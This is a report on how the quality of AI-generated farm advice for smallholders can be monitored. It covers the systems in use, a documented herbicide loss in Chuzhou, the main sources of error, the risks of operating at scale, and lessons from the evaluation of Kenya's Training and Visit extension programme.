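# Monitoring the quality of AI advice given at scale to smallholder farmers

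## How AI advice reaches smallholder farmers

A smallholder is a farmer who works a small plot, usually under two hectares, mostly with family labour. Smallholders run most of the world's more than 570 million farms, as Collis, Kinyua and colleagues note in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026). In the last few years, governments, charities and companies have begun to offer these farmers advisory systems that use a language model to answer questions about planting, fertiliser, pests or pesticides by phone or app. The deployer is the organisation that runs such a system and is responsible for it. Monitoring the quality of the advice means finding out, while farmers are using the system, whether its answers are sound, whether farmers follow them, and what happens in the field afterwards. Monitoring is difficult because the answer goes out in seconds, usually before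 any agronomist has seen it, and the crop that would show whether it was right may be months from harvest.

### Extension services and the farmers they miss

Advising farmers was a public task long before AI. An extension service is an organised public or private service that advises farmers. Pethe (2026) writes in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, an essay on AI advice in India and Kenya, that more than 100 countries run such services, whose agents carry findings from research stations and universities to villages.

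Pethe counts 731 farm science centres that train farmers in India and about 200,000 public agents. That is one agent for about 1,150 farmers, while the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization recommends one for 750. Government agents reach only about 10% of Indian farm households. Estimates for Kenya vary a good deal. Pethe gives one officer for about 5,000 farmers, while *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2012 government figure of one for 1,000 and later estimates several times worse. The recommended ratio there is one for 400. Access is also unequal. Pethe reports that officers are 22 times more likely to reach a large farmer than one with less than a hectare, and that women and people in remote or dry areas also get fewer visits.

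Other advisers fill part of the gap. About 42% of Indian agricultural households got technical advice from at least one source in the main season of 2019, and much of it came from neighbours and input dealers, the shopkeepers who sell seed, fertiliser and pesticide. A dealer knows the local crops and is open every day, but earns more when the farmer buys more, so the advice may well be biased towards extra spraying. These alternatives are the baseline for judging an AI system, because a farmer who gets a mediocre answer from a chatbot might otherwise have had the dealer's opinion or no advice.

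Low cost is a large part of AI's appeal. Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* puts in-person advice at up to Rs 3,300 per farmer a year and one AI chatbot at Rs 33, well under a US dollar. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* puts conventional extension at around $5 per farmer a year and estimates that services mixing AI with human advisers bring it below $1. The saving is therefore between fivefold and a hundredfold, depending on which estimate of the cost of conventional advice is used.

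### One question, step by step

Collis and colleagues follow an example call through a typical system. The rains are late, and a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, calls to ask in Swahili when she should plant.

A speech recognition model turns the recording into Swahili text, and a translation model turns the text into English, the language in which most of these systems reason. A sorting module then labels the question as one about beans that needs weather data, and the system requests a forecast from an outside provider. The language model receives the question and the forecast, finds the relevant planting advice in a store of documents, and writes a reply in English. The translation model puts the reply into Swahili, a speech synthesis model turns it into audio, and the farmer hears it 5 to 8 seconds after her question.

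In the middle step of this sequence, called retrieval-augmented generation, the model answers from documents fetched for the question as well as from what it learned in training. Most of the teams that Collis and colleagues describe filled the document store with dozens of sources, some with more than a hundred. Typical sources were manuals from CGIAR, the international network of agricultural research centres, and KALRO, Kenya's national research organisation. Qualified staff had to check them by hand for outdated or irrelevant material. Retrieval gives the deployer some control over what the model draws on, but the system may still fetch the wrong passage, or the model may add something that no passage contains.

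AI advice systems differ in their features and in how farmers reach them. MahaVISTAAR, a generative AI chatbot run by the Indian state of Maharashtra, tailors its answers to the farmer's village or district and shows their source, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). Some systems add soil maps or market prices, and some accept a photograph of a sick plant. Answers on a telephone line have to be short enough to follow by ear, whereas an app can show pictures and longer text, so the phone line may give poor advice even if the app tests well.

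Several programs handle each question, so an error in the reply can come from any of them. For example, speech recognition or translation may change the name of the farmer's crop before the question reaches the language model. A deployer that keeps only the final reply cannot tell where the error arose. Tracing it requires the recording, the transcript, the translated question, the retrieved passages, the forecast and the English draft.

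Response time also limits how AI advice can be checked. All five teams in the initiative that Collis and colleagues report on struggled to get spoken replies consistently under 5 seconds. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25 and still ended just below 10 seconds, which implies that its callers had once waited about four minutes. Any check that runs before the answer goes out, such as a second model reading the draft for dangerous doses, adds to the delay. Much of the checking therefore has to happen afterwards, on stored conversations.

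### The systems in use and their scale

Farmer.Chat, one of the largest AI systems built for farming, comes from Digital Green, a nonprofit that earlier spread advice through videos of farmers teaching other farmers. In 2024 Singh and colleagues reported that it had reached 15,000 farmers, who had asked 300,000 questions, in four countries. Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* put the totals by June 2026 at more than 1.6 million farmers and 8 million answers, in 16 languages, across India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Brazil and Zimbabwe. The Rockefeller Foundation reports over 10 million queries, a figure that may be higher because some questions got no answer or because the counting methods differed. The answers come from generative AI, but not necessarily from the strongest models. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) describes fine-tuning small, cheap models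 such as OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, which dates from 2024. A high score for the newest model on a farming test is therefore weak evidence about the advice Farmer.Chat gives.

India's government launched its own system, Bharat-VISTAAR, on 17 February 2026. A farmer can dial 155261 from any mobile phone and talk to an AI voice assistant called Bharati, which replies in conversational language (Free Press Journal, *Bharat Vistaar agriculture AI tool launched in India*). The service also works through a website, an app and a chatbot, and it covers weather, market prices, pests, soil and 18 central government schemes. By July 2026 it had served over 300,000 farmers and handled more than 7.2 million queries, according to the Press Information Bureau's official summary, *The New Era of Indian Agriculture and Allied Sectors* (2026). In November the state of Telangana moved to offer it to farmers in Telugu,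 the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) reported.

These totals are hard to interpret. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), from the government policy institute NITI Aayog, gives a figure more than 400 times the number of farmers served, presumably because it counts everyone the underlying data systems could reach. The official counts of farmers and queries also work out to about 24 queries per farmer in roughly five months, compared with about five per farmer for Farmer.Chat over its whole life. Perhaps a small group uses Bharat-VISTAAR heavily, or each turn of a conversation counts as a query. Some queries are also not requests for farming advice. Kisan e-Mitra, an older government chatbot, had answered more than 9.3 million questions by December 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau, but the World Bank describes these as questions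 about welfare payments. A wrong answer to such a question can cost a farmer money without affecting the crop. A deployer has to sort its questions by subject to know how much agronomic advice it gives.

Kisan Sarathi, another Indian government platform, relies on human experts. It routes a farmer's call or message to staff at farm science centres and research institutes, who can see the farmer's earlier questions and reply in 13 regional languages. The Press Information Bureau's *The Kisan Sarathi Platform* (2026) reports 29.5 million registered farmers in June 2026, nearly all of whom signed up at a farm science centre, but only 1.92 million queries since the launch in 2021, or about one for every fifteen registered farmers. Bharat-VISTAAR received nearly four times as many queries in its first months. Registration is evidently a poor measure of use, and a service that depends on experts'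 time can hardly grow as fast as an automated one.

The best-documented group of generative systems is the AIEP initiative (Agricultural Information Exchange Platform), which the Gates Foundation funded and the German development agency GIZ ran. Five consortia built pilots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar between late 2023 and early 2025, all with language models:

- Farmer.Chat itself, from Digital Green and its partners.
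- dynAg, from a consortium under two international crop research centres, which serves Bihar through an app and a phone line.
- Tech4Her, from the Indian farm company DeHaat and the consultancy Dalberg, for women farmers and the extension agents who work with them.
- A telephone service in both regions on the voice network of the company Viamo.
- A WhatsApp assistant in Kenya from the charity Opportunity International, Safaricom's DigiFarm and the software firm Gooey.ai, which grew out of a trial with 150 users in Malawi.

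Farmers also receive AI advice without asking a question. In 2025 the Indian government texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers. Someone can read such a message before it goes out, and everyone in a district can receive the same one. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, so an expert can't approve its replies in advance.

Some farmers put their questions to a general chatbot outside these systems, such as ChatGPT or the assistant inside a messaging app. There seems to be no good count of them. The companies behind these products watch for misuse and some kinds of dangerous content, but they have little reason to check whether a fungicide dose suits chickpeas in Bihar, and no extension service sees the exchange. What a deployer learns from monitoring its own system applies to these farmers only by analogy.

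### From the answer to the harvest

AI advice helps or harms farmers through a chain of four steps: the farmer receives an answer, understands it, acts on it, and brings in a harvest. Any step can fail even if the one before it succeeds. Development agencies plan projects around similar chains. The five AIEP teams agreed on a common set of indicators organized much like these chains, and all five collected them, except for some data points that proved infeasible.

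The AI's answer is the easiest step to observe. The system can store every exchange within seconds at almost no cost, and the main expense is paying agronomists to grade a sample. To find out whether the farmer understood the answer, someone has to ask, either in the same conversation or in a phone survey some days later, at the cost of a short interview. The farmer acts within days or weeks, and the deployer can learn what they did cheaply by asking them or, at many times the cost, by visiting the field. The harvest comes months later. Measuring the advice's effect on it soundly is the most expensive observation, because it requires weighing the crop both on farms that had the advice and on comparable farms that did not.

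At these prices, one field visit would almost certainly cost more than the Rs 33 a year that the deployer spends on each farmer, so monitoring everything after the first link has to rely on samples.

Checking only the first link, the quality of the answers, can miss a lot. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 answers are sound, that farmers understand two thirds of those, and that they act on half of what they understand. A test of the answers alone would show 90% success, but sound advice would change what happens on only 300 farms. The assumption about understanding is plausible, since 33% of the more than 800 users surveyed in the AIEP pilots said that the information was not easy to understand. Less educated farmers said so more often, and 30% of those surveyed had a university or other higher degree, so the share among ordinary smallholders is probably higher. Farmers would also misunderstand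 or not act on some harmful answers, but they may not follow bad advice at the same rate as good advice. For example, a confident instruction to spray is easier to carry out than a careful one to inspect the field twice a week.

Farmers who understand the advice may still not apply it. Half of the surveyed farmers who had not applied the advice blamed the cost or availability of inputs. Pethe imagines a Kenyan maize grower whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that devastates maize, and recommends a spray she cannot afford. An agronomist grading the transcript might well mark that answer correct, even though she could not follow the recommendation.

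The person who receives AI advice may not be the one who farms the plot. Farmer.Chat's users in Kenya include government extension agents and lead farmers, experienced growers who each pass advice on to 15 to 30 others. One wrong answer to a lead farmer can reach as many as 30 other farmers but appear in the logs as a single conversation. A survey that calls back only the registered user would miss the other farmers who followed the advice.

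There is less evidence about the later stages of the chain. In August 2026 India's junior agriculture minister, Ramnath Thakur, told parliament in a written reply that Bharat-VISTAAR had received 7.2 million queries, but that the government had not comprehensively assessed AI's effect on farming (IndiAgri, *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact*, 2026).

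## How wrong advice does harm on a farm

A harmful answer is one that would probably damage the crop, the farmer's income, someone's health or the environment if the farmer followed it. A July 2026 case from eastern China is documented all the way from question to dead crop because the farmer kept the conversation and let a reporter read it.

### The sesame field in Chuzhou

Wu, a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, Anhui province, had been asking an AI app for about a year when to sow, when to spray and how to use fertiliser. He doubted the answers at first, but they worked well enough in the field that he stopped checking them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*. On 10 July he asked how to clear weeds from his rice paddy, and then how to get rid of weeds and pests in his sesame in one go, spraying by drone. The app returned a complete plan for spraying 100 mu (about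 6.7 hectares) of sesame from the air, with two herbicides, haloxyfop-P and fomesafen, and two insecticides, thiamethoxam and an emamectin product. Wu mixed the chemicals and sprayed the whole field.

The next day the seedlings were dying faster than the weeds. Wu lost about 150 mu (10 hectares, or 25 acres). Chinese media put the damage at around 150,000 yuan, a little over US$20,000.

Haloxyfop-P kills grasses and largely spares broad-leaved plants, so it was a reasonable choice. Fomesafen kills broad-leaved weeds. Soybean tolerates it, but sesame is itself a broad-leaved plant (TechRadar, *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*). In the fullest Chinese account, a Litchi News report on the Phoenix news portal (凤凰网, *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎*, 2026), pesticide dealers near the farm said that fomesafen is a soybean herbicide and must not be used on sesame. Agricultural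 technicians said that some other crops can survive it, but only if the grower aims the spray at the weeds. This is not possible with a drone, which sprays everything beneath it.

Wu's question was also hard to answer. Liu, Zhao, Ni and colleagues surveyed the main growing areas for *Status and suggestions for weed control in sesame fields in China* (2024) and found 86 species of weed but only 15 herbicides in use. Broad-leaved weeds were difficult to control almost everywhere, partly because growers have so few products to choose from. A careful agronomist might well have told Wu that no spray would do everything he wanted, but the app gave him a full plan.

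Small print at the top of the conversation warned that AI output may contain errors and that users should verify it, but Wu had never noticed it. He said a single sentence of caution in the plan itself would have prevented the loss, though this cannot be checked. When he asked the app what had gone wrong, it identified fomesafen as the cause. This suggests the app had access to the relevant information on 10 July, though the second question was easier because Wu had by then reported that the sesame was dead. The company's customer service said that the software has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet, and that staff would look for the source of the error.

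Free human advice was available too. Anhui runs a farm hotline, 12316, with agricultural specialists on the line, and township technicians who visit fields. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), a post from a television channel in Guizhou province, describes the hotline and also names the chatbot as Doubao, a popular Chinese assistant. Other accounts leave it unnamed, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* lists the product as not publicly confirmed. (Another register, in OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), mistook mu for acres and so made the field six times too large.)

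Wu's case is limited evidence about smallholders because his field was five times the usual upper limit for a smallholding and he seems to have used a general consumer app with no extension service behind it. But the chemistry would be the same on a small plot. At Wu's loss of 1,000 yuan per mu, a farmer with half a hectare of sesame would lose 7,500 yuan, about US$1,000, and possibly the year's main cash crop.

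For monitoring, the most important part of Wu's story is the year of good answers. Suppose that one answer in 200 is harmful and that a farmer acts on 100 answers a year. About 61% of such farmers (0.995 to the power of 100) would get no harmful answers all year, which would seem a sensible reason to stop checking. Yet 10,000 farmers acting on 100 answers each would receive about 5,000 harmful ones. A farmer can't learn such a low error rate from personal experience, but the deployer can because it holds everyone's conversations.

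### How soon the damage shows, and whether anyone can trace it

Wu knew within a day that something was wrong, and there was only one likely cause. Most bad advice is harder to detect. Whether a farmer notices and reports an error depends on how long the damage takes to appear and whether the farmer can connect it to the advice.

| When the damage shows | Example | Other explanations the farmer may reach for | Can the farmer trace it? |
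|---|---|---|---|
| Within days | A herbicide unsuited to the crop kills the seedlings | Few, since unsprayed plants nearby survive | Usually |
| After about two weeks | Seed sown too deep or too early comes up thinly | Bad seed, birds, a dry spell | Sometimes |
| At harvest | Too little fertiliser or late weeding cuts the yield | Rain, pests, poor soil | Rarely |
| Over years | Excess nitrogen acidifies the soil, or spraying without protection harms health | Age, illness, worn-out land | Almost never |

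The slow errors can easily cost more in total. Suppose a system recommends half the right amount of fertiliser, and this takes 10% off a maize crop that would have yielded two tonnes per hectare. A farmer with half a hectare loses 100 kilograms. The difference between a good rainy season and a poor one is often several times that, so the farmer has no reason to suspect the advice. If 10,000 farmers follow it, there might not be any complaints, but they lose 1,000 tonnes, worth about US$200,000 at $200 a tonne. That is almost ten times the loss in Chuzhou.

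Harm that appears quickly is usually easier to trace to its cause, but there are exceptions. A farmer who gets a headache the evening after spraying may well blame the sun. A buyer who rejects a harvest over residues of a forbidden pesticide does so months after the spraying, but names the chemical. Wrong advice can also appear to work. If a farmer sprays healthy plants on a chatbot's advice, the plants stay healthy and the farmer may credit the chatbot, having lost only the price of the pesticide.

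A deployer that waits for complaints will therefore hear mainly about errors in the table's top row. To find the others, it has to check the answers themselves or compare fields.

### Where the errors come from

Collis and colleagues describe a question that was garbled before it reached the language model. A Hindi speaker asked about mushrooms using the English word, pronounced "mushraum". The system transcribed this as "machchharon", which the translation step turned into "mosquitoes", and the search then fetched irrelevant material. Hindi speakers also write the word for paddy in Latin letters as either "dhaan" or "dhan", and two of the best translation models, from Google and the Indian government's Bhashini programme, mistook some of these spellings for the word for money. Speech and translation models generally handle Hindi well. For Bhojpuri or Gikuyu, the tools often performed too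 poorly for the pilots to offer a service.

A mushroom grower will ignore an answer about mosquitoes because it is obviously wrong. Plausible errors, such as a neighbouring crop, a different number or a similar product name, are more dangerous. TechRadar's story about Wu lists his four chemicals as "high-efficiency flupyrimethalin", "flusulfasulfaether", "thiamethoxazine" and "methyl salt", which are evidently machine translations from Chinese. A farmer who took that list to a shop could come home with the wrong products. Keeping chemical names out of the translation step would help prevent this. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026), a test of farm advice in Bengali, kept chemical names, doses and units identical across six dialects, and a live service could do the same.

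Advice can give the wrong dose because of faulty arithmetic as well as false facts. If a label calls for 2 millilitres per litre of water, a farmer with a 15-litre backpack sprayer needs 30 millilitres per tank. If the farmer is told "2 millilitres per tank", the product and the number are right, but the dose is a fifteenth of what it should be. The pest survives, and the farmer concludes that the product was fake. Timing matters as much, because many herbicides are safe for a crop at one stage of growth and damaging at another.

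Recommendations for outdated and banned products come from old text. Governments agreed in 2011 to phase out the insecticide endosulfan worldwide, but manuals printed before then may still recommend it. A model that was trained on such manuals, or that retrieves one, can repeat the recommendation. Approval also differs by country. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a design for an advisory system in Ghana that addresses language models' lack of grounding in national pesticide rules. The system would check each draft against a database of registered active ingredients and crop growth stages before an agronomist sees it. If the database also listed the approved crops, this kind of check would have stopped the fomesafen recommendation. It would be useful only while someone kept the database up to date.

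Missing safety steps are harder to notice. A reply may name the right product and dose but leave out the gloves, how long to keep children out of the field, or how many days must pass between the last spray and the harvest. The crop does well, but the harm falls on whoever sprays it or eats it. The risk is probably higher for phone services than for apps, because warnings are easy to cut from a short reply. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) sets a rule that a reply about pesticides should cite the label or official material and should never recommend doses outside the label or unclear mixtures.

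Advice that is correct in one region can also do harm in another. Southern Ghana has two rainy seasons a year and the north has one, so a planting date that suits a maize grower near Kumasi could ruin a grower near Tamale. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) notes that locally approved products, planting calendars and soil practices vary within a single country. An agronomist who grades such advice without knowing where the farmer lives would mark it correct.

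Farmers often leave out information the system needs. Reza and colleagues observe that real questions may omit the crop, describe symptoms that fit many diseases, or ask for a dose without enough detail to give one safely. A good adviser would ask for the missing details, and the researchers' test grades models on whether they request the most informative one. Asking wouldn't have helped Wu, who had supplied both the crop and the spraying method.

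Finally, some advice calls for things the farmer cannot afford. The previous section's maize grower, who couldn't afford the recommended spray, loses her crop to the caterpillar much as if she had never asked. Other farmers improvise, which can be worse than doing nothing. They may buy half the quantity and spread it thinly, which kills the weakest insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed, or they may borrow from the dealer against the harvest.

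### An early test of ChatGPT

Tzachor, Devare and colleagues (2023) raised several of these problems soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Large language models and agricultural extension services*, published in *Nature Food*, they tested it on questions from African farming. According to a press release from the lead author's university, *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), the team used versions 3.5 and 4. The replies on fall armyworm were ambiguous about pesticides. For cassava in Nigeria, ChatGPT recommended herbicides but got the timing wrong, badly enough to damage the crop.

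Three of the co-authors, Koo, Devare and King, give a milder account in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, calling the cassava answers "not technically inaccurate, but not particularly helpful". The replies were too generic, for instance in leaving out the best practice for each growth stage, or they recommended materials that poor farmers might not be able to buy. The two accounts may describe the same replies. If a herbicide recommendation doesn't mention growth stage, one grader will call it incomplete and another wrong, because a farmer who follows it may spray at the wrong time. The second reading seems better for a monitoring system, since what matters is what the farmer would do next.

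This was a small trial, which its co-authors describe as a quick experiment, and it used models that are now long out of date, so it is poor evidence about what AI can do in December 2026. According to the press release, nobody oversaw how farmers used these models or answered for the results. Governments and charities now run dedicated services that use vetted documents and store conversations, so somebody can oversee how farmers use those services and answer for the results. Wu found that general chatbots still lack this oversight and accountability.

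Chemical errors persist even when models have better sources. When Reza and colleagues gave their six models the correct official passage, between 4% and 7% of answers still contained chemical advice that the passage did not support. Extra training on farming material improved one model's general answers but made it less likely to refuse unsafe questions. A deployer who fine-tunes a model for agriculture therefore needs to retest whether it refuses unsafe questions.

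### One fault on thousands of farms

Human extension agents make mistakes too, but a thousand of them make mostly different ones. An AI advisory system serves thousands of farmers from one model and one document store, so a fault in either reaches all of them. The rains or a pest outbreak also prompt farmers across a district to ask the same question in the same week.

Errors that share a cause may not raise the average amount of harm, but they concentrate it in fewer, larger events. Suppose 10,000 farmers ask about the same pest and each has a 2% chance of a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is 200 whether the errors are independent or share a cause. If they are independent, the standard deviation is 14, so the total will almost always fall between about 160 and 240. If they all come from one shared fault, there is a 98% chance that nobody gets a harmful answer and a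 2% chance that all 10,000 farmers do.

Real systems lie somewhere in between. For *N* farmers, an error probability *p*, and a correlation *ρ* between one farmer's bad answer and another's, the variance of the total number of bad answers is *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation in this example from 14 to about 141. A system with a low average error rate can therefore still have occasional very bad weeks. A bad week does more damage than the same losses spread over a year, because neighbours who would normally lend seed or food have lost their crops too, and the shops run out of seed for replanting.

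Shared faults are easier to repair, because the deployer can fix them all at once. Correcting a document or blocking a product changes every later answer, whereas retraining a thousand extension agents takes years. A repeated fault is also easier to find in a sample of conversations than a thousand unrelated mistakes. These benefits depend on speed, though, because a review that finishes a month after the spraying season can protect only next year's crop.

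Advice can also do harm at scale when every individual answer is right. Suppose a system recommends tomatoes because they fetched a high price last year. If it reaches 30% of the growers who supply a town, and a third of those double their tomato area, the harvest rises by 10%. If each 1% rise in supply lowers the price by 2%, which is plausible for a perishable crop with one local market, the price falls by about 20%. Growers as a group then take in 12% less than before (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88) and have to pay for the extra planting. The lower price also hurts growers who never used the service.

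These figures are illustrative, and the effect would be much weaker for maize or wheat, which traders can store and move between regions. Long before chatbots, farmers also produced gluts by planting crops that had sold at high prices the year before. A widely used system could make these gluts larger by advising many growers to plant the same crop in the same month. Farmers could not trace such a loss to the advice, and an agronomist would find no error in the transcript. The deployer could see the problem before planting by counting how many growers in each market's area it had advised to plant the same crop.

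## What evaluations of farm extension found and where they went wrong

Governments were trying to find out whether farm advice works long before chatbots began giving it. The World Bank alone put about $4 billion into extension projects over two decades, according to *Agricultural Extension* (Gautam, 2000). The best-documented attempt to measure what such spending achieved comes from Kenya, where two pairs of economists analysed the same farm survey and reached opposite conclusions.

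### Training and Visit in Kenya

Training and Visit was a system for managing extension agents by a fixed timetable. In the Kenyan version, an agent served 400 to 800 farm families, sorted them into eight groups and visited each group once a fortnight. An agent could not talk to all 50 to 100 families in a group in one day, so he or she dealt mainly with five to ten "contact farmers" and demonstrated the work due in the next two weeks. Their neighbours were supposed to watch and copy. Specialists trained the agents for a full day every fortnight, and research scientists trained the specialists once a month.

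Kenya tried the system in two districts in 1982. A World Bank project then took it to 30 of the country's 41 districts within three years, and a second project continued it until 1998. The Bank promoted the same model in more than 70 countries between 1975 and 1995, according to Anderson and Feder's *Agricultural Extension* (2004).

This fast launch left almost no farming district without the system, so evaluators had little to compare it with except earlier years. Such comparisons can mislead. Kenya's maize yields grew by 6.3% a year before 1982 and by 5% a year afterwards, but the slowdown was no longer statistically significant once Gautam allowed for rainfall. Bharat-VISTAAR also opened across a whole country at once, so its evaluators will have much the same problem. Adding languages or states one at a time, as with Telugu in Telangana, lets them compare early districts with late ones,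 provided that the two groups are similar.

### A return of more than 100%

The strongest evidence in favour of Training and Visit came from *The Impact of T&V Extension in Africa* (Bindlish and Evenson, 1997). Bindlish worked at the World Bank, which also published the journal the article appeared in. The article used a survey of 676 farm households in seven Kenyan districts in 1990–91. Bindlish and Evenson related the value of each farm's crops to its land, labour and other inputs, the weather, the farmer's characteristics and the number of extension agents per farmer in the area. If two farms match in everything else and the one with more agents per farmer in its area produces more, this method attributes the difference to the agents.

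The estimated marginal rate of return, or what one more dollar of spending would earn, was more than 100%. The same method gave 28% for Kenya's older extension system in 1981–82 and 91% for Training and Visit in Burkina Faso.

The researchers reconstructed some of the data. They estimated how many agents had worked in each place in earlier years by asking staff working in 1991 how long they had been in their posts, then adjusting for colleagues who had moved away. For a separate analysis of when farmers took up each practice, they relied on farmers' memories going back as far as 1979. They acknowledged that these memories could be wrong, but had no other way to date the changes.

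Bindlish and Evenson also foresaw the main objection to their estimate. Governments like to post agents where farming already goes well, which makes extension look more productive than it is. They tested for this and found no upward bias, but conceded that it was a real possibility.

Economists call this problem selection bias. Suppose a fertile district harvests 3 tonnes per hectare and has two agents per thousand farmers, while a dry district harvests 1 tonne and has one agent per thousand, and the agents have no effect in either. Comparing the two districts would still suggest that one extra agent per thousand farmers adds 2 tonnes per hectare. More formally, let *β* be the true effect of agents on output and *γ* the effect of fertile soil. A calculation that leaves out soil will estimate *β* + *γ* × Cov(agents, soil) / Var(agents). If soil affects output, the second term is zero only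 when the posting of agents is uncorrelated with soil fertility.

In *Reconsidering the evidence on returns to T&V extension in Kenya*, Gautam and Anderson (1999) reanalysed the 1990 data. They corrected several processing and measurement errors, which made the positive return less robust. They then allowed each region its own baseline level of output, so that differences between regions no longer counted as the agents' effect. The positive return disappeared, and they could not reject the hypothesis that Training and Visit had had no impact between 1982 and 1990. Bindlish and Evenson had already thanked Gautam in an endnote for finding an error in their count of agents per farmer, but maintained that correcting it made little difference to the economic results. Gautam and Anderson called the study a "striking example" of how much innocuous data errors and the choice of model can change a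 result.

Their reanalysis does not prove that the agents were useless. If staffing differed mostly between regions, the regional baselines would absorb any real effect of the agents along with the effect of the soil, and Gautam and Anderson could not establish what caused the regional differences. But the estimated return fell from over 100% to a level indistinguishable from zero after one reasonable change to the model, so it is a poor basis for spending public money.

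In 1997 the World Bank's evaluation department had interviewers revisit as many of the surveyed households as they could find. A Kenyan university institute ran the survey, to keep it separate from both the extension service and the Bank. Gautam now had data for 1982, 1990 and 1997, so he could study changes in output instead of levels, and the bias changed direction. Output had grown fastest in the poorer areas, which were catching up, while the agents were still concentrated in the better ones. A simple comparison of changes therefore made extension appear to reduce production. When Gautam also allowed for each area's yield at the start, he found no significant effect of extension.

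Evaluators of AI advice can easily repeat the 1990 mistake. Farmers choose whether to call, and partner organisations choose whom to sign up, so the people who use the service are likely to be better educated and better connected than their neighbours, as they were in the AIEP pilots. Their yields would probably be higher even if the advice were worthless. To correct for this difference later, evaluators need records of who signed up, when and through whom, which take little effort to keep.

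### From the visit to the harvest

Gautam also checked each step between the agent's visit and the harvest. The table compares the plan with what the survey of 1997 found.

| Step | Plan | Finding in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents meet contact farmers in the field | Every fortnight | 7% of contact farmers had such meetings even once a month |
| Farmers in general see an agent regularly | 20–30% at least monthly | 2% |
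| Neighbours learn from contact farmers | Neighbours watch and copy | 31% knew of a contact farmer, and about 18% had ever had advice from one |
| Farmers apply the advice | Wide adoption | About 40% had applied any |
| More agents lead to more adoption | Yes | No detectable link for agents posted since 1982 |
| Output rises | Sustained increase | No significant effect |

Farmers still approved of the advice, and 86% rated it useful and applicable. The World Bank's *Agricultural Extension* (1999), a short summary of the evaluation of the same name, cautions that "useful" is a popular but poorly defined indicator. A farmer may well call a recommendation useful when they think it is sound for someone with more land or cash. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer has the same weakness, and it also misses farmers who have given up on the service. Even an accurate approval rating of 86%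 would not provide the counterfactual an evaluation needs, which is how the same farmers would have done without the advice.

Gautam got a better test by accident in 1996, when the Bank suspended its payments and the project went without this money for almost the whole year. Among contact farmers, who should have been the first to miss their fortnightly visits, 60% noticed no change, as did 88% of other farmers. The government may have kept the service going with other money, but Gautam thought it more likely that there was very little service to miss. An AI deployer could use a long outage as a similar test by checking how many regular users tried again, complained or turned to someone else.

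Gautam also asked farmers what they would pay. The median answer was 160 Kenyan shillings a year, when the government was spending about 876 shillings per farm family. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that farmers valued the advice at well below its cost. Their other answers help explain why. More than two thirds wanted fewer than one visit every three months. They also wanted help with complex matters such as choosing fertiliser, but the agents mostly repeated simple messages about maize that many farmers had known before 1982.

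Gautam found that more than 80% of the farmers who knew about a recommended practice had adopted it, even when it was complex, and concluded that lack of information was the main obstacle. But that share could be high even if information changed little, because farmers who use top-dressing fertiliser, for example, necessarily know about it, while those who heard of it once and ignored it may have forgotten. A deployer that phones users and asks which advice they remember will overstate adoption for the same reason.

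Official field visits were the least informative evidence. Gautam describes motorcades of three to five vehicles visiting farmers who had done well, many of whom kept a diary for dignitaries to sign. In one district, two donors were funding rival extension programmes, and representatives of both came on the same visit. Local staff were visibly uncomfortable because they did not know which programme to praise. The farmers in AI companies' promotional videos have usually also been chosen because they did well.

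### Whom the advisers answer to

The Kenyan service carried on like this for some fifteen years partly because hardly anyone in it had a reason to find out how well it worked. Anderson and Feder explain how this happens in public extension generally. Prices, credit, weather and neighbours all affect a harvest, so managers cannot tell what a particular agent contributed and instead track what they can count, such as staff, budgets and visits. Knowing this, agents have little reason to prepare well for visits or update their skills, and may put their time into work that pays better, such as selling inputs on commission. They also prefer to visit larger, better-off farmers, who can offer something in return and are more likely to show good results.

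Only farmers can easily see whether an agent is any good, but they usually have no say over the agent's pay or posting. In Kenya, supervisors checked that agents kept to their routes but not how good their meetings were. The extension service had almost no management information, and Gautam had trouble finding out even how many agents it employed. The project's rating was also negotiated. The evaluation department settled on "marginally satisfactory" after talks with the Bank's Africa region, which still contested it.

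AI deployers report the numbers of registered users and questions answered in nearly every announcement. Like the number of visits by extension agents, these are easy to count. Deployers do have one advantage, because a manager can judge the advice from stored conversations without knowing how it affected the harvest, whereas an agent's supervisor had to go along on the visit.

The farmer's position has changed less. A government or charity normally pays for the service, so a farmer who gets bad advice can do little except stop calling. The logs will show that the farmer stopped, but not whether the reason was a wrong answer, a lost phone or the end of the season.

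### Farmer field schools

In a farmer field school, a group of about 25 farmers meets every week through a growing season to study a crop in the field. They learn to tell harmful insects from useful ones and to decide when spraying is worthwhile. Indonesia introduced the schools for rice in 1989, and many other countries followed. Such intensive teaching costs a lot per farmer, so the economic case for it depended on graduates passing on what they had learned.

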